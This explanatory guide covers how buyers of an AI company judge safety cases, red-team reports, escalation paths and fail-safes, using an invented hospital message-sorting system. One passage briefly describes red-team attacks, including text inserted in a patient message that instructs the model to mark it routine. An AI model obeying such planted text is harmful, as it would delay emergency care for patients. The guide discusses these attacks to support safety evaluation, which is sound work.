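# How a buyer judges the safety case, red-team findings, escalation paths and fail-safes of a high-stakes AI system

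## What a buyer of an AI company is asked to judge

Due diligence is a buyer's investigation of a company, which deal lawyers call the target, before committing to complete the purchase. When the target sells ordinary software, the investigation covers questions such as who owns the code and which licences it depends on. If the target sells artificial intelligence for high-stakes uses, the buyer must also decide whether to believe the seller's evidence that the system is safe. High-stakes uses are those in which a wrong output or an outage can cause death, injury, loss of rights or very large financial loss.

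Law firms have begun to put this task on their checklists. Reed Smith's 2026 guide for buyers and boards, *AI deals, no illusions*, lists five things to evaluate when a system has high-stakes uses: safety cases, red teams, escalation paths, fail-safes and quality assurance. The guide covers them in one sentence, without defining the terms, most of which come from engineering, or explaining how to evaluate these things. A legal team cannot easily fill the gap from its own experience. According to *Digital Diligence*, a guide to AI in corporate transactions, the first instinct in many deals is to send anything technical to the specialists in intellectual property, privacy, cybersecurity and contracts, but dividing the work this way does not reliably expose brittle evaluation and monitoring.

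Technology buyers already know how to review quality assurance, the routine checking that software does what its specification requires. Its results normally become evidence in the safety case. The other four items on Reed Smith's list need more explanation.

### An invented example

A hypothetical company, the target of an acquisition, sells hospitals a system that reads patients' messages and sorts each one as emergency, urgent or routine. The system handles 2 million messages a year, of which 1%, or 20,000, are emergencies. It runs on a third party's model, which the target pays to use. The system passes the 3% of messages it can't sort with confidence to a nurse, and the target promises that the nurse will see each one within 10 minutes.

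The target company claims that the system sorts fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies as routine. Its evidence is a test in which the system missed none of 600 emergencies. A message about chest pain that is wrongly sorted as routine may wait hours before anyone reads it.

### Four kinds of evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry, and describes its later spread to fields such as healthcare and high-rise building. In the invented example, the claim about 1 emergency in 1,000 would be the main claim, and the test with 600 emergencies would be part of the evidence for it. The setting matters to a buyer because an argument about adult outpatients may not hold for a children's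 hospital.

Safety engineers expect a company to develop the safety case alongside the system, from first design to retirement. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion already reached. A company that is for sale and never had a safety case is strongly tempted to do the latter, since it can write one for the buyer in a few weeks. The document's date and earlier versions are therefore among the first things worth asking for.

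A red team consists of people or automated systems that try to make an AI system fail or cause harm, in order to find its weaknesses. A red team testing the message sorter might bury the signs of a stroke in a question about parking, or insert text that instructs the model to mark the message as routine. The law firm Skadden advises buyers to ask how well a model performs under such attacks, in rare or extreme cases, and at larger scale. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies red-teaming, along with tests and user studies, as empirical evidence inside a safety case. A red-team report can therefore weaken a claim or support it. A failed attack supports a claim only if the attackers were skilled and had a fair chance of succeeding.

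An escalation path is the route by which a doubtful case or an incident reaches someone with the authority and time to act. The nurse's queue is one. The hospital needs another for incidents, so that a doctor who finds a wrongly sorted message can reach someone who can switch the system off. A rule at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, specifies who receives an alert, how long they have to assess it and what they should do if they remain unsure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that automated monitors watch the company's most capable models during training and testing that involves tools, and that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the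 alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The article reports only the rule's design, so a buyer would also want the record of how often the teams met the limit.

A fail-safe is a design that brings the system to a safe state when part of it fails. OpenAI's default is similar because unresolved doubt leads to a pause, but people still have to do the pausing. In the message sorter, the part most obviously outside the target's control is the third party's model. If that model stops responding, a fail-safe could send every message to hospital staff unsorted, with a warning that sorting has stopped. If the messages instead sit in a queue that nobody watches, the system has no fail-safe.

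American federal agencies already face a similar demand. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* summarises a memorandum under which agencies should ensure human oversight of healthcare AI and build in fail-safe mechanisms. The US government text also directs agencies to plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs below an appropriate level. These rules apply to agencies, not to private acquisitions, but a target that sells to federal hospitals will probably encounter them through its customers.

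The safety case sets out the claim that the system is safe enough to use, the red team then tries to disprove it, and the escalation paths and fail-safes limit the harm if the claim proves false. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the general principle as layers of protection, so that if one fails, others help to prevent harm, limit its consequences or alert someone who can intervene.

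The layers also depend on one another, which a checklist tends to hide. The target's safety case will usually cite the nurse as a reason the system is safe, so a shortage of nurses can make the argument false even if the software doesn't change. The nurse sees only the messages the system is unsure about. An emergency that the system confidently labels routine never reaches her, so testing or red-teaming has to find that weakness in advance. A red team that attacked only the model has produced no evidence about the queue. A buyer who hands each item to a different adviser could receive four satisfactory reports on a system whose parts do not work together.

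### What each side knows as the deal proceeds

In the first stage of most acquisitions, the buyer knows only what is public: the marketing, any published test results and perhaps some regulatory filings. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence*, a memo for company boards, recommends a specialist legal review of AI assets at this stage, before the parties sign a term sheet (a short outline of price and main terms). The memo describes AI deals as competitive and fast-paced, which partly explains why buyers might skip the review.

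A confidentiality agreement comes next and allows the seller to share private documents. Haynes Boone's *Addressing AI Risks in Merger and Acquisition Transactions* (2026) recommends that the agreement prohibit anyone from putting the disclosed information into AI systems without prior consent. This protects the seller's secrets, but a buyer who wants to use a language model to search thousands of test logs for the safety review would need consent first.

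The seller then opens a data room, a secure online store of documents, and answers the buyer's written requests. The buyer sees the safety case and the red-team reports there for the first time, but the seller has usually chosen what goes in. Reed Smith writes in a second alert on AI deals that sellers know their systems' behaviour and limitations intimately, while buyers must rely on the seller's formal statements, due diligence and outside assessments. The firm advises buyers to request testing logs, which are harder to tidy than a summary, along with evaluation records and internal communications about how the system behaves, so that they can check whether the seller's disclosures are complete.

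Signing the purchase agreement commits both parties to its terms. Closing, when ownership and money change hands, may follow the same day or months later. SpaceX, for example, announced its $60 billion purchase of Anysphere, the startup behind the coding tool Cursor, in June 2026 and completed it in August, Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. Engineers keep working between signing and closing, so the system the buyer receives can differ from the one it examined before signing. Skadden therefore suggests that the target promise not to make material changes to the model's architecture or datasets during that time.

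During integration, after the deal closes, the buyer combines the two businesses and finally has full access. Reed Smith recommends code scans, data and privacy audits and security testing within 60 to 90 days. Any hazard found at this stage is the buyer's responsibility. The buyer learns more as the process goes on but finds it harder to withdraw, so problems are least expensive to discover early, when the buyer can see least.

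A buyer may not get everything the seller knew, even after the deal closes. In *The company is not the capability*, Obhan and Chimni recount how Google paid a reported $2.4 billion in July 2025 to hire the chief executive and core research leaders of Windsurf, an AI coding company, and to license its technology. Days later, Cognition AI bought the rest of the business. Safety knowledge can also be lost to a buyer when people leave. If the three people who ran the message sorter's tests leave before closing, the buyer gets their reports but loses the chance to ask what they left out.

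The seller has an incentive to present its evidence favorably because the price depends on what the buyer believes. Skadden warns that AI-driven value can disappear when models underperform outside carefully controlled demonstrations. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight* notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has increased enforcement against "AI-washing", the overstatement of what a company's AI is or does. But a seller can make a system look better than it is without saying anything false, for example by leading with the hospital where it works best, or by supplying the red-team report from after the repairs and omitting the one from before.

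The seller also has a reason to disclose faults. A false statement in the purchase agreement can expose the seller to a claim, and listing a known fault in the agreement's schedules will often protect against one. The seller may therefore become more candid late in the process, once lawyers start to settle the wording, so a buyer should leave enough time to investigate any new disclosures.

Some doubts will remain at signing whatever the buyer does. Jones Day's *Buying The Black Box* (2026) argues that buyers sometimes abandon attractive companies over unresolved risks that they could have priced, shared or fixed. The firm's clearest example is uncertainty about where training data came from, where the likely loss is money. The advice fits the message sorter less well, because a lower price compensates the buyer for the risk of a missed emergency but doesn't protect the patient.

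### What evidence each kind of target holds

A buyer judging safety evidence can more usefully group AI companies by who trained the model and who knows the setting in which people use it than by what they sell. The three groups are model developers, specialist vendors and companies whose product runs on another company's model. Reed Smith's guide groups companies by what they sell and identifies four kinds.

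A model developer can be expected to hold the deepest evidence about its own model, including training records, evaluations of what the model can do and red-team reports. It can also change the model and repeat the tests. Laws now make some of this material public. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. However, the framework addresses catastrophic and "systemic" risks. Evidence about those risks is very little help to a hospital that needs to know whether the model will recognise a heart attack in a badly spelled message.

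The buyer of a model developer may not find a finished safety case either. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, it listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced. A smaller developer will probably have less.

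A specialist vendor sells to one sector, such as healthcare or finance, and knows the setting well. Katten's *AI Deals Call for Tailored Approach to Address Hidden Risks* notes that these companies often face sector regulation as well as AI risk. The regulation can help the buyer because it forces the vendor to write things down. For example, England's National Health Service (NHS) has a standard for makers of health software, DCB0129. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, it requires a clinical safety officer, a clinical safety case report and a hazard log. The hazard log is a running list of ways the system could cause harm, with the control, owner and status of each.

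The manufacturer must share the safety case report with the health organisation that deploys the software. Manufacturers of medical devices also keep a risk management file under the international standard ISO 14971. The NHS guidance treats that file as proprietary, so customers have no right to see it, but the manufacturer must tell them about the risks that remain. A buyer of the company can compare the report in the data room with the copy that hospitals received, and ask for the risk file that hospitals never saw. The requirements may change, since NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* page invited views on improving the standard until 11 September 2026.

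The remaining kind of target builds its product on a rented model. This is the common case, as Globes' *Don’t let your AI become a deal breaker* observes that only a handful of companies build everything themselves. Such a target should have tests of its own product, records of its instructions to the model and logs of what users did with the answers. It may have little information about the underlying model beyond what the supplier publishes. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Risks to M&A Deals Require Early Planning and Model Testing* reports that buyers now seek warranties about up-to-date model cards, which are short documents describing a model's purpose, tests and limits. A target that rents its model can pass on the supplier's card but is poorly placed to vouch for it.

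A model supplier can also withdraw after an acquisition. On 28 August 2026, soon after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's maker, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop providing its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. Its contract with Cursor allowed cancellation for a limited time after a change of control. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that OpenAI later extended access, then reversed the decision in December under a new agreement with stronger protections. If a hospital system were forced to switch models in this way, its existing safety tests would no longer describe the product in use.

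The maker of the message sorter belongs to two of these kinds. It is a specialist vendor, so it should have a hazard log and people who understand hospitals. It also builds on another company's model, so it cannot inspect the component that decides whether a message is an emergency, and neither will the buyer be able to after the deal closes.

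## Deciding which uses to examine and getting access to them

A buyer who cannot inspect the message sorter's model can still find out where and how hospitals use the sorter. The buyer should start there, because a test result means little until the buyer knows which patients and hours it covers.

### Listing and ranking the uses

The seller's customer list is a starting point, but it doesn't show what customers do with the product, and they often use software in ways its makers never planned. Before American federal agencies buy an AI system, they must identify its "reasonably foreseeable" uses and make an early judgment about whether any of them is high-impact. This requirement comes from *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-22 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies'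 spending and management.

The buyer of a whole company has an advantage over those agencies, because most of the uses already exist. Contracts and order forms list the planned uses. The others show up in usage logs, broken down by customer and hour, and in support tickets, where hospital staff describe what they were trying to do. If the target sells to federal hospitals, part of the list may be public, since most agencies publish an inventory of their AI uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 90 deployed high-impact uses in its inventory, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

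The list should also include the buyer's planned uses, because a use that begins after closing can be more dangerous than any the target has today. The memo for boards on Mondaq argues that the investigation should cover the buyer's future AI strategy.

With the list complete, the buyer can rank each use by how severe the worst likely harm is, how many people it could reach, and how easily a person could still prevent it. The last of these is the easiest to misjudge, because a person involved in the process may have no real chance to catch an error. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for federal agencies, said human review alone does not make a use lower risk. According to OPM, an official who independently reviews the underlying record can lower the risk, but agencies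 must treat the use as high-impact if officials merely ratify the AI's output.

The same test applies to hospitals. A nurse who reads the patient's whole message can catch an error, but one who only confirms the label probably won't. For 97% of messages, or 1.94 million a year, no nurse checks the label at all.

Suppose the invented company's logs show three uses. Most hospitals use the system to sort ordinary messages, as the target intended. One hospital also has patients recovering from surgery report their symptoms through it overnight, and hasn't told the target. Several hospitals use the monthly counts of each label to plan staffing.

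| Rank | Use | Worst likely harm | People exposed each year | Chance for a person to step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorting ordinary messages | Death | 1.96 million messages, about 19,600 of them emergencies | Staff read routine messages the same day, perhaps hours late |
| 2 | Overnight messages after surgery | Death | 40,000 messages, about 400 of them emergencies | Nobody reads routine messages until morning |
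| 3 | Planning staff numbers | Too few nurses on a busy day | Indirectly, all patients | Managers can correct the plan before the shift |

Ordinary sorting comes first because it handles 49 times as many emergencies, and a delay of hours can still kill. The overnight use also needs its own examination. The figure of 400 assumes that 1% of overnight messages are emergencies, and the share is probably higher among people just out of surgery. If the target's 600 test emergencies included no such patients, the test gives no error rate for them. A buyer who wants to sell the sorter to every hospital as an overnight service should examine the overnight use first.

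### How European law classes AI uses

The buyer can check this ranking against the classes that regulators use, which also indicate what paperwork the target should have. The buyer needs to know where the target operates and where users can reach the product, as noted in an article on AI acquisitions in the National Law Review. These locations matter more than where the target has its head office.

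The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk by two routes. The product route (Article 6(1)) covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body, as many medical devices do. The stand-alone route (Article 6(2) and Annex III) covers a list of uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services.

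Both sets of duties now start later than the Act first provided. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its preamble gives as reasons the late arrival of technical standards and of national bodies to carry out assessments. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the new dates:

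| Class | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses (Annex III) | Biometrics, employment, education, migration, essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I, section A) | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Industrial machinery is no longer in the second class. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that equivalent requirements will come through the EU's machinery rules instead.

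The message sorter could fall into either class. Annex III includes systems for the emergency triage of patients, which the Commission's draft guidelines on classification discuss by name, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. If the sorter is also a medical device that needs outside assessment, the product route applies too. A careful buyer would plan for the earlier date. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) will not settle the matter, because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*.

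Under the Omnibus, a system is a safety component if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance or service efficiency are excluded. Sellers therefore have a reason to claim less for a product when dealing with regulators than when selling it to customers. If the target describes the sorter as an inbox organiser in its regulatory file but promises in its sales slides that it will catch heart attacks, the buyer can find the contradiction in an afternoon by comparing the two.

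The Act also has a grace period for systems already on the market, which the Omnibus clarifies. Significant design changes can end that protection, so a buyer who plans to rebuild the product after closing shouldn't rely on it.

### What American agencies must do

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, contains the American government's test for its own use of AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as health, safety, civil rights or access to credit. OMB presumes that patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment meet the test. An official who thinks a particular use does not must say so in writing. For high-impact uses, agencies must:

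1. test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks;
2. complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development work reviews and the person accepting the risk signs;
3. monitor the system for poor performance and harm;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe;
6. give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
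7. let users and the public give feedback.

An agency that cannot comply must stop using the AI, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Small, short pilots are exempt.

The deadline was 3 April 2026, and FedScoop's survey of agencies shows that a classification can change when duties depend on it. The Environmental Protection Agency changed an AI records system from high-impact to not high-impact. The Department of Energy did the same with two uses involving Microsoft's Copilot, removing them from the requirements. Those changes may have been correct, but a seller has a similar incentive to lower a hazard's rating before a sale, so a buyer should ask for earlier ratings and the reasons for each change.

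The federal rules apply to vendors through contracts. Under M-25-22, which covers contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after April 2025, vendors must give agencies the access and time to complete an independent evaluation. The agency must use its own test data, which should resemble the data in real use and be inaccessible to the vendor. A later memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), adds terms for large language models and expires after two years unless OMB extends it. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* lists the documents vendors must supply under the later memorandum, including model and system cards, acceptable use policies and user guides.

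A target with recent federal customers should therefore have some of this material ready. If it tells a buyer that outside testing is impossible, the buyer should compare that answer with what the target promised in its federal contracts.

### The request list

A vendor can answer a request for "all safety documents" with a folder of policies. Specific requests are harder to satisfy with documents written for the sale. *AI Company Due Diligence Framework*, a question list from UT Ventures at the University of Tennessee, includes several questions that suit high-stakes systems: what the error rate is in production and how the company measures it, what happened after customers met errors, and how long it would take to reconstruct the trail behind a particular output. The table below applies the same approach to the message sorter.

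| Evidence | What to request | What a gap may suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Every dated version, the hazard log, the signed acceptance of residual risk, and the data behind each test figure | With no earlier versions, the company may have written it for the sale. With no signature, perhaps nobody has accepted the risk |
| Red team | Reports from before and after repairs, the raw attempts, and the testers' skills, time and access | Without the raw attempts, nobody can recalculate the attack success rate |
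| Escalation paths | The incident log, staff rotas, and the nurse queue's waiting times by hour | An empty incident log after millions of messages probably means that staff are not recording incidents |
| Fail-safes | Records of outages and drills, the steps for restoring an earlier version, and the model supplier's notice terms | Without drill records, the fail-safe may exist only as a design |
| Classification | The written EU and US classifications, with the reasons and any changes | The company may not know which duties apply to it |

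UT Ventures' own list of warning signs includes benchmark results that appear only in sales pitches, which it links to cherry-picking, and a refusal to give a live, unscripted demonstration, which it links to hidden human labour. The list includes no figures for how often these signs are right, so they are better for choosing the next question than for reaching a verdict.

A missing document can also have an innocent cause. A company with 20 employees may do sensible tests but keep poor records, or the model supplier may hold the document. The buyer should ask the seller to state in writing whether each missing document never existed, is with someone else, or is confidential. Depending on the answer, the buyer can commission a test that nobody ran, ask the supplier for its report, or send an outside evaluator to read a confidential one.

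Jones Day advises pricing or sharing an unresolved risk, but this works poorly when the record of safety incidents is missing, because the buyer doesn't yet know what risk it would be pricing.

### Four depths of access

Documents are the easiest form of access for the seller to provide, and they give it the most control over what the buyer sees. Deeper access reduces that control and exposes more of the seller's secrets.

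| Access | What the buyer can learn | What it costs the seller in secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the company claimed, tested and recorded, and when | Little, although prompts and test methods may be trade secrets |
| Interviews | Why staff made their choices, what they left out, and where they disagree | Know-how, and news of the sale spreading among staff |
| Test environment | How the system responds to messages the seller did not choose | Enough repeated queries might help a buyer copy the model's behaviour |
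| Production logs | Real errors, real waiting times and unplanned uses | The most: patients' data, customers' secrets and the company's full record |

Interviews work best when the buyer asks different people the same question separately. An engineer may say that the nurse sees doubtful messages within 10 minutes, while the person who runs the queue knows that nobody covers it during the shift change.

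The buyer can use a test environment without having the source code or the model. M-25-21 directs agencies that lack such access to query the system and observe the output, or to give the vendor test data and obtain the results. Querying the system is the stronger test, because the other option relies on the vendor to run the test honestly and only once. A buyer of the message sorter could have emergency doctors write several hundred messages, with the misspellings and digressions of real patients, and submit them in one session. The vendor can see any message its servers receive, so the buyer should hold some back to repeat the test on a later version.

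Even a good test covers only the messages that somebody thought to write. Only production logs, of the four, can show, for instance, that a hospital sends its surgical patients to the sorter at night. But a log records the label the system gave, not whether it was correct, so someone must find out what happened to a sample of the patients whose messages the system marked as routine.

### Limits before closing

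Until closing, the buyer and the target are separate companies, and competition law limits how far the buyer can act as though it owned the target. In the United States, the parties to larger deals must notify the authorities and wait before the buyer takes control. EU merger law has a similar rule. Lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping". In 2018 the European Commission fined the telecoms group Altice €124.5 million for obtaining vetoes over its target's ordinary business and receiving detailed commercial information before it had clearance. Courts later reduced the fine slightly.

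A safety reviewer may therefore report a fault, but should not direct the target's engineers or decide which hospital receives a repair first. If the fault endangers patients now, the buyer should tell the target's clinical safety officer in writing the same day and leave the target to act. Any promise not to change the model before closing needs an exception for urgent safety repairs. Otherwise, the target would have to choose between breaking its contract and leaving a known hazard in place.

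If the two companies compete, exchanging prices, customer terms or product plans can break the law whatever the size of the deal. Companies usually use a clean team, a small group of outside advisers and employees who have no part in the competing business. The clean team reads the raw material and passes on only conclusions that lawyers have checked. For example, it could report that the sorter misses signs of stroke in messages written in Spanish, without naming the hospitals involved.

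Confidentiality terms in the target's contracts may also forbid it to share a hospital's records or the model supplier's test reports, and asking for consent reveals that the company is for sale. The buyer can limit this disclosure by choosing only the one or two hospitals whose use ranks highest.

Patients' messages need the most care. Under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, a vendor may use and disclose them only as the law and its contracts with the hospitals allow. A vendor that is up for sale has no general right to show them to bidders. Removing names is not enough to anonymize them, because patients also mention their streets, employers and relatives. Federal guidance offers limited help. Collins (2026), in *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*, reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, found that the Office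 of Management and Budget (OMB) had not clearly explained how agencies should audit AI systems that process sensitive information.

An outside evaluator can often work within all these limits. With the hospitals' permission, the evaluator works on the target's computers, runs the buyer's hidden test, searches the logs and releases only totals. The totals could include how many messages waited more than 10 minutes for the nurse, or how many patients whose messages the system marked as routine reached an emergency department within a day. The buyer should choose and instruct the evaluator. The seller can reasonably ask to remove trade secrets from the report, but not unfavorable findings.

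### People and time

OMB directs agencies to bring together staff from different fields when they buy AI, and an acquisition needs a similar mix. For the message sorter, five people would be enough: a safety engineer to lead the work, an emergency doctor or nurse, a machine-learning engineer, a security tester, and a lawyer who knows privacy and competition law. Only the safety engineer needs to work on the review full time throughout. Legal diligence on the deal is "never a proxy for a compliance audit", according to Mondaq's memo, so the target's compliance with the law needs a separate check.

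In an eight-week deal, the team could spend the first week listing and ranking the uses, sending the requests and asking for a live demonstration using the team's own messages. It should also ask for the test environment and the logs that week, since permission from hospitals and the model supplier will probably take longest. The team reads documents and holds interviews in the second and third weeks, then tests the system and searches the logs for the next three. In the seventh week it gives its findings to the negotiators, who can use them to settle the price and terms. The eighth week is reserved for faults that the seller discloses late. A ten-week deal leaves two more weeks for repairs and repeat tests.

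With only six weeks, the team should first drop the lowest-ranked uses, here the staffing plans, and record that nobody examined them. Next it can skip general policies and public benchmark scores, which contain little about how this system treats these patients, and then interview fewer people. It should keep the hidden test of ordinary sorting, the search of the incident and queue records, and one drill where the team watches the target cut off the model. If the seller refuses all three, everything the buyer knows about the system's safety comes from the seller.

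## What a safety case for an AI system contains

A safety case can be a 200-page report, a diagram or a folder of linked files, but the format matters less than whether the necessary parts are there and fit together. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the arguments hold. The paper is about the most capable general-purpose models, but the division works for almost any AI product.

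They also distinguish a safety case from a collection of test results and from a checklist of good practices, both of which sellers are more likely to have. The author of a safety case must explain why the evidence is enough, and the reader assumes the system is unsafe until the explanation is convincing.

### The ten parts

The four components contain ten parts a buyer can look for. The right-hand column shows what the maker of the message sorter might write.

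| Part | What it contains | For the message sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | The statement that the whole case must establish | The sorter is safe enough for ordinary messages from adult outpatients |
| System description | Every component, including the people | The rented model and its version, the target's instructions to it, the rule for deciding which messages are doubtful, and the nurse |
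| Operating setting | Who uses the system, where and when | Hospitals that staff the nurse's queue day and night and read routine messages the same day |
| Hazard log | Each way the system could cause harm, with its control, owner and status | An emergency labelled routine, a doubtful message that waits too long, a supplier's outage |
| Acceptance criterion | How much risk is tolerable | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies sorted as routine |
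| Argument | The reasoning from the evidence to the claim | A control keeps each hazard within its limit |
| Evidence | Test results, records and analyses | The test with 600 emergencies, the queue's waiting times |
| Assumptions | What the author takes as true without proving it | The test messages resemble real ones |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after all controls, and who accepted it | Up to 20 missed emergencies a year, with a signature |
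| Period of validity | The date or change that ends the case | A new version of the supplier's model |

The target of 1 emergency in 1,000 is too narrow to be the top claim of the safety case. It doesn't cover emergencies that the system labels urgent, emergencies that wait an hour for the nurse, or any message that arrives while the supplier's model is down. The target works better as the acceptance criterion for the worst hazard, under a broader claim that the sorter is safe enough to use.

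That broader claim applies only within the operating setting in the table. Overnight use for surgical patients falls outside that setting, so the target would have to extend the safety case to cover it or ask the hospital to stop.

Safety engineers use three terms in a hazard log that are easy to confuse. Feakins and colleagues, following an international guide to safety terms, define a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and a risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. The model's trouble with misspelled words is a hazard, and labelling a misspelled description of a heart attack as routine would be a hazardous event. If a log contains only vague hazards, such as "model error", the buyer has nothing to test.

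The log should also show that the target tried to remove each hazard before settling for a control. The target could remove part of the danger by sending every message that mentions chest pain to the nurse, regardless of the model's confidence. If it can't remove a hazard, it can make the harm less likely, for example by improving the model, or less severe, for example by asking hospitals to read routine messages within two hours.

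An acceptance criterion needs a reason as well as a number. If the sorter missed 1 in 1,000 emergencies, the most the target allows, it would label 20 of the year's 20,000 emergencies as routine. That could be an improvement if hospital staff used to overlook more than 20, or a new danger if they used to read every message within an hour. British safety regulation also requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means the company must keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than the benefit justifies. A sorter that meets the 1 in 1,000 limit would still fail the ALARP test if a cheap change could halve the number of misses.

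The risk that remains after mitigation is the residual risk. Feakins and colleagues describe a "risk owner", who either accepts it or commits more resources to reducing it. In a small company, the risk owner may be a founder who plans to leave after the sale. The buyer should find out who signed off on the risk and what they knew, because after closing someone on the buyer's side will have to decide whether to accept the same risk.

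The period of validity is the easiest part for companies to leave out. In an example by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and build software around it, and for a limited amount of extra training. Once the model exceeds those margins, the developer must prepare a new safety case. The sorter's safety case would naturally expire when the rented model is replaced by a new version, when the sorter is used for a new group of patients, or when hospitals change how quickly they read routine messages.

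### A small safety case in words

The parts are easier to judge when the author sets them out as a chain of claims. A short version for the message sorter could read:

- Claim 1: The sorter is safe enough for ordinary messages from adult outpatients, in hospitals that staff the nurse's queue day and night.
- Argument: The hazard log covers every serious way the sorter could delay treatment of an emergency, and claims 1.1 to 1.5 show that a control keeps each one within its limit.
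- Claim 1.1: The sorter labels fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies as routine. Evidence: the test with 600 emergencies.
- Claim 1.2: Staff read messages labelled urgent soon enough to treat any emergency among them. Evidence: hospitals' reading times.
- Claim 1.3: The nurse sees each doubtful message within 10 minutes. Evidence: the queue's waiting times.
- Claim 1.4: If the supplier's model stops, staff receive every message unsorted, with a warning. Evidence: records of drills and outages.
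- Claim 1.5: No new version of the model sorts patients' messages until it has passed the same tests. Evidence: release records and the supplier's contract.

Setting out the case this way shows that the target has offered evidence for claim 1.1 but none for the other four, although a patient could die if any of those four is false.

Engineers usually draw such a chain as a diagram, in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the 1990s, rectangles contain claims (called goals), parallelograms contain the strategy for dividing a goal into smaller ones, and circles (called solutions) refer to the evidence. Other shapes hold the context, assumptions and justifications, and a small diamond marks a goal that still lacks support. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case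 based on GSN.

The other notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which the British safety consultancy Adelard developed. It uses fewer symbols and places a written argument between each claim and whatever supports it. Omitting that argument is a common fault. Feakins and colleagues found a published CAE example in which the claim that an AI system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack rested on evidence with no argument in between.

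Claim 1.1 has the same fault. To get from "no misses among 600" to "fewer than 1 in 1,000", the target must argue that the test messages resemble real ones, that doctors labelled them correctly, and that its engineers did not tune the system on those messages. It must also justify the sample size, because 600 emergencies are not enough by themselves. A buyer can find such gaps without knowing either notation by asking the target's safety engineer to explain each link aloud.

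### What machine learning adds

In ordinary software, an engineer can often trace a safety requirement to the lines of code that meet it. The message sorter has no such lines for recognising a heart attack, because its model learned from examples. Its safety case therefore needs an argument about those examples and about how the model behaves on new ones.

The University of York's method for building that argument, published in 2021, is called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, each with a list of evidence to produce and a GSN pattern for the argument. Applied to the sorter, they would run as follows:

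1. Scope: the team decides which of the whole system's safety requirements depend on the model. The model has to recognise emergencies, but the nurse's response time is a matter for another part of the case.
2. Requirements: the team turns those needs into measurable demands on the model, including how well it must cope with misspellings, slang and very long messages.
3. Data: the team specifies what the examples must be like, collects them and checks them. It keeps separate sets for development and for the final test.
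4. Learning: the team records how it chose and adjusted the model, and why it rejected the alternatives.
5. Verification: the team tests the finished model on data that the developers have not used.
6. Deployment: the team checks the model inside the real product and plans how to detect its errors in use.

The data requirements are the most useful part to a buyer. Under AMLAS, data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevant messages come from patients rather than medical students imitating them. A complete set includes messages sent at night and messages from people in their eighties. The labels are accurate if doctors agree on which messages are emergencies, and a balanced set has enough of the rare emergencies to train and test the system.

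An average can hide poor performance in a small group. Suppose 30 of the 600 test emergencies were in Spanish. If the sorter missed 1 in 20 of these on average, it would still get all 30 right about one time in five, and the reported error rate for Spanish would be zero. The safety case should therefore list the number of test cases for each important group (age, language, condition, time of day) as well as the error rate.

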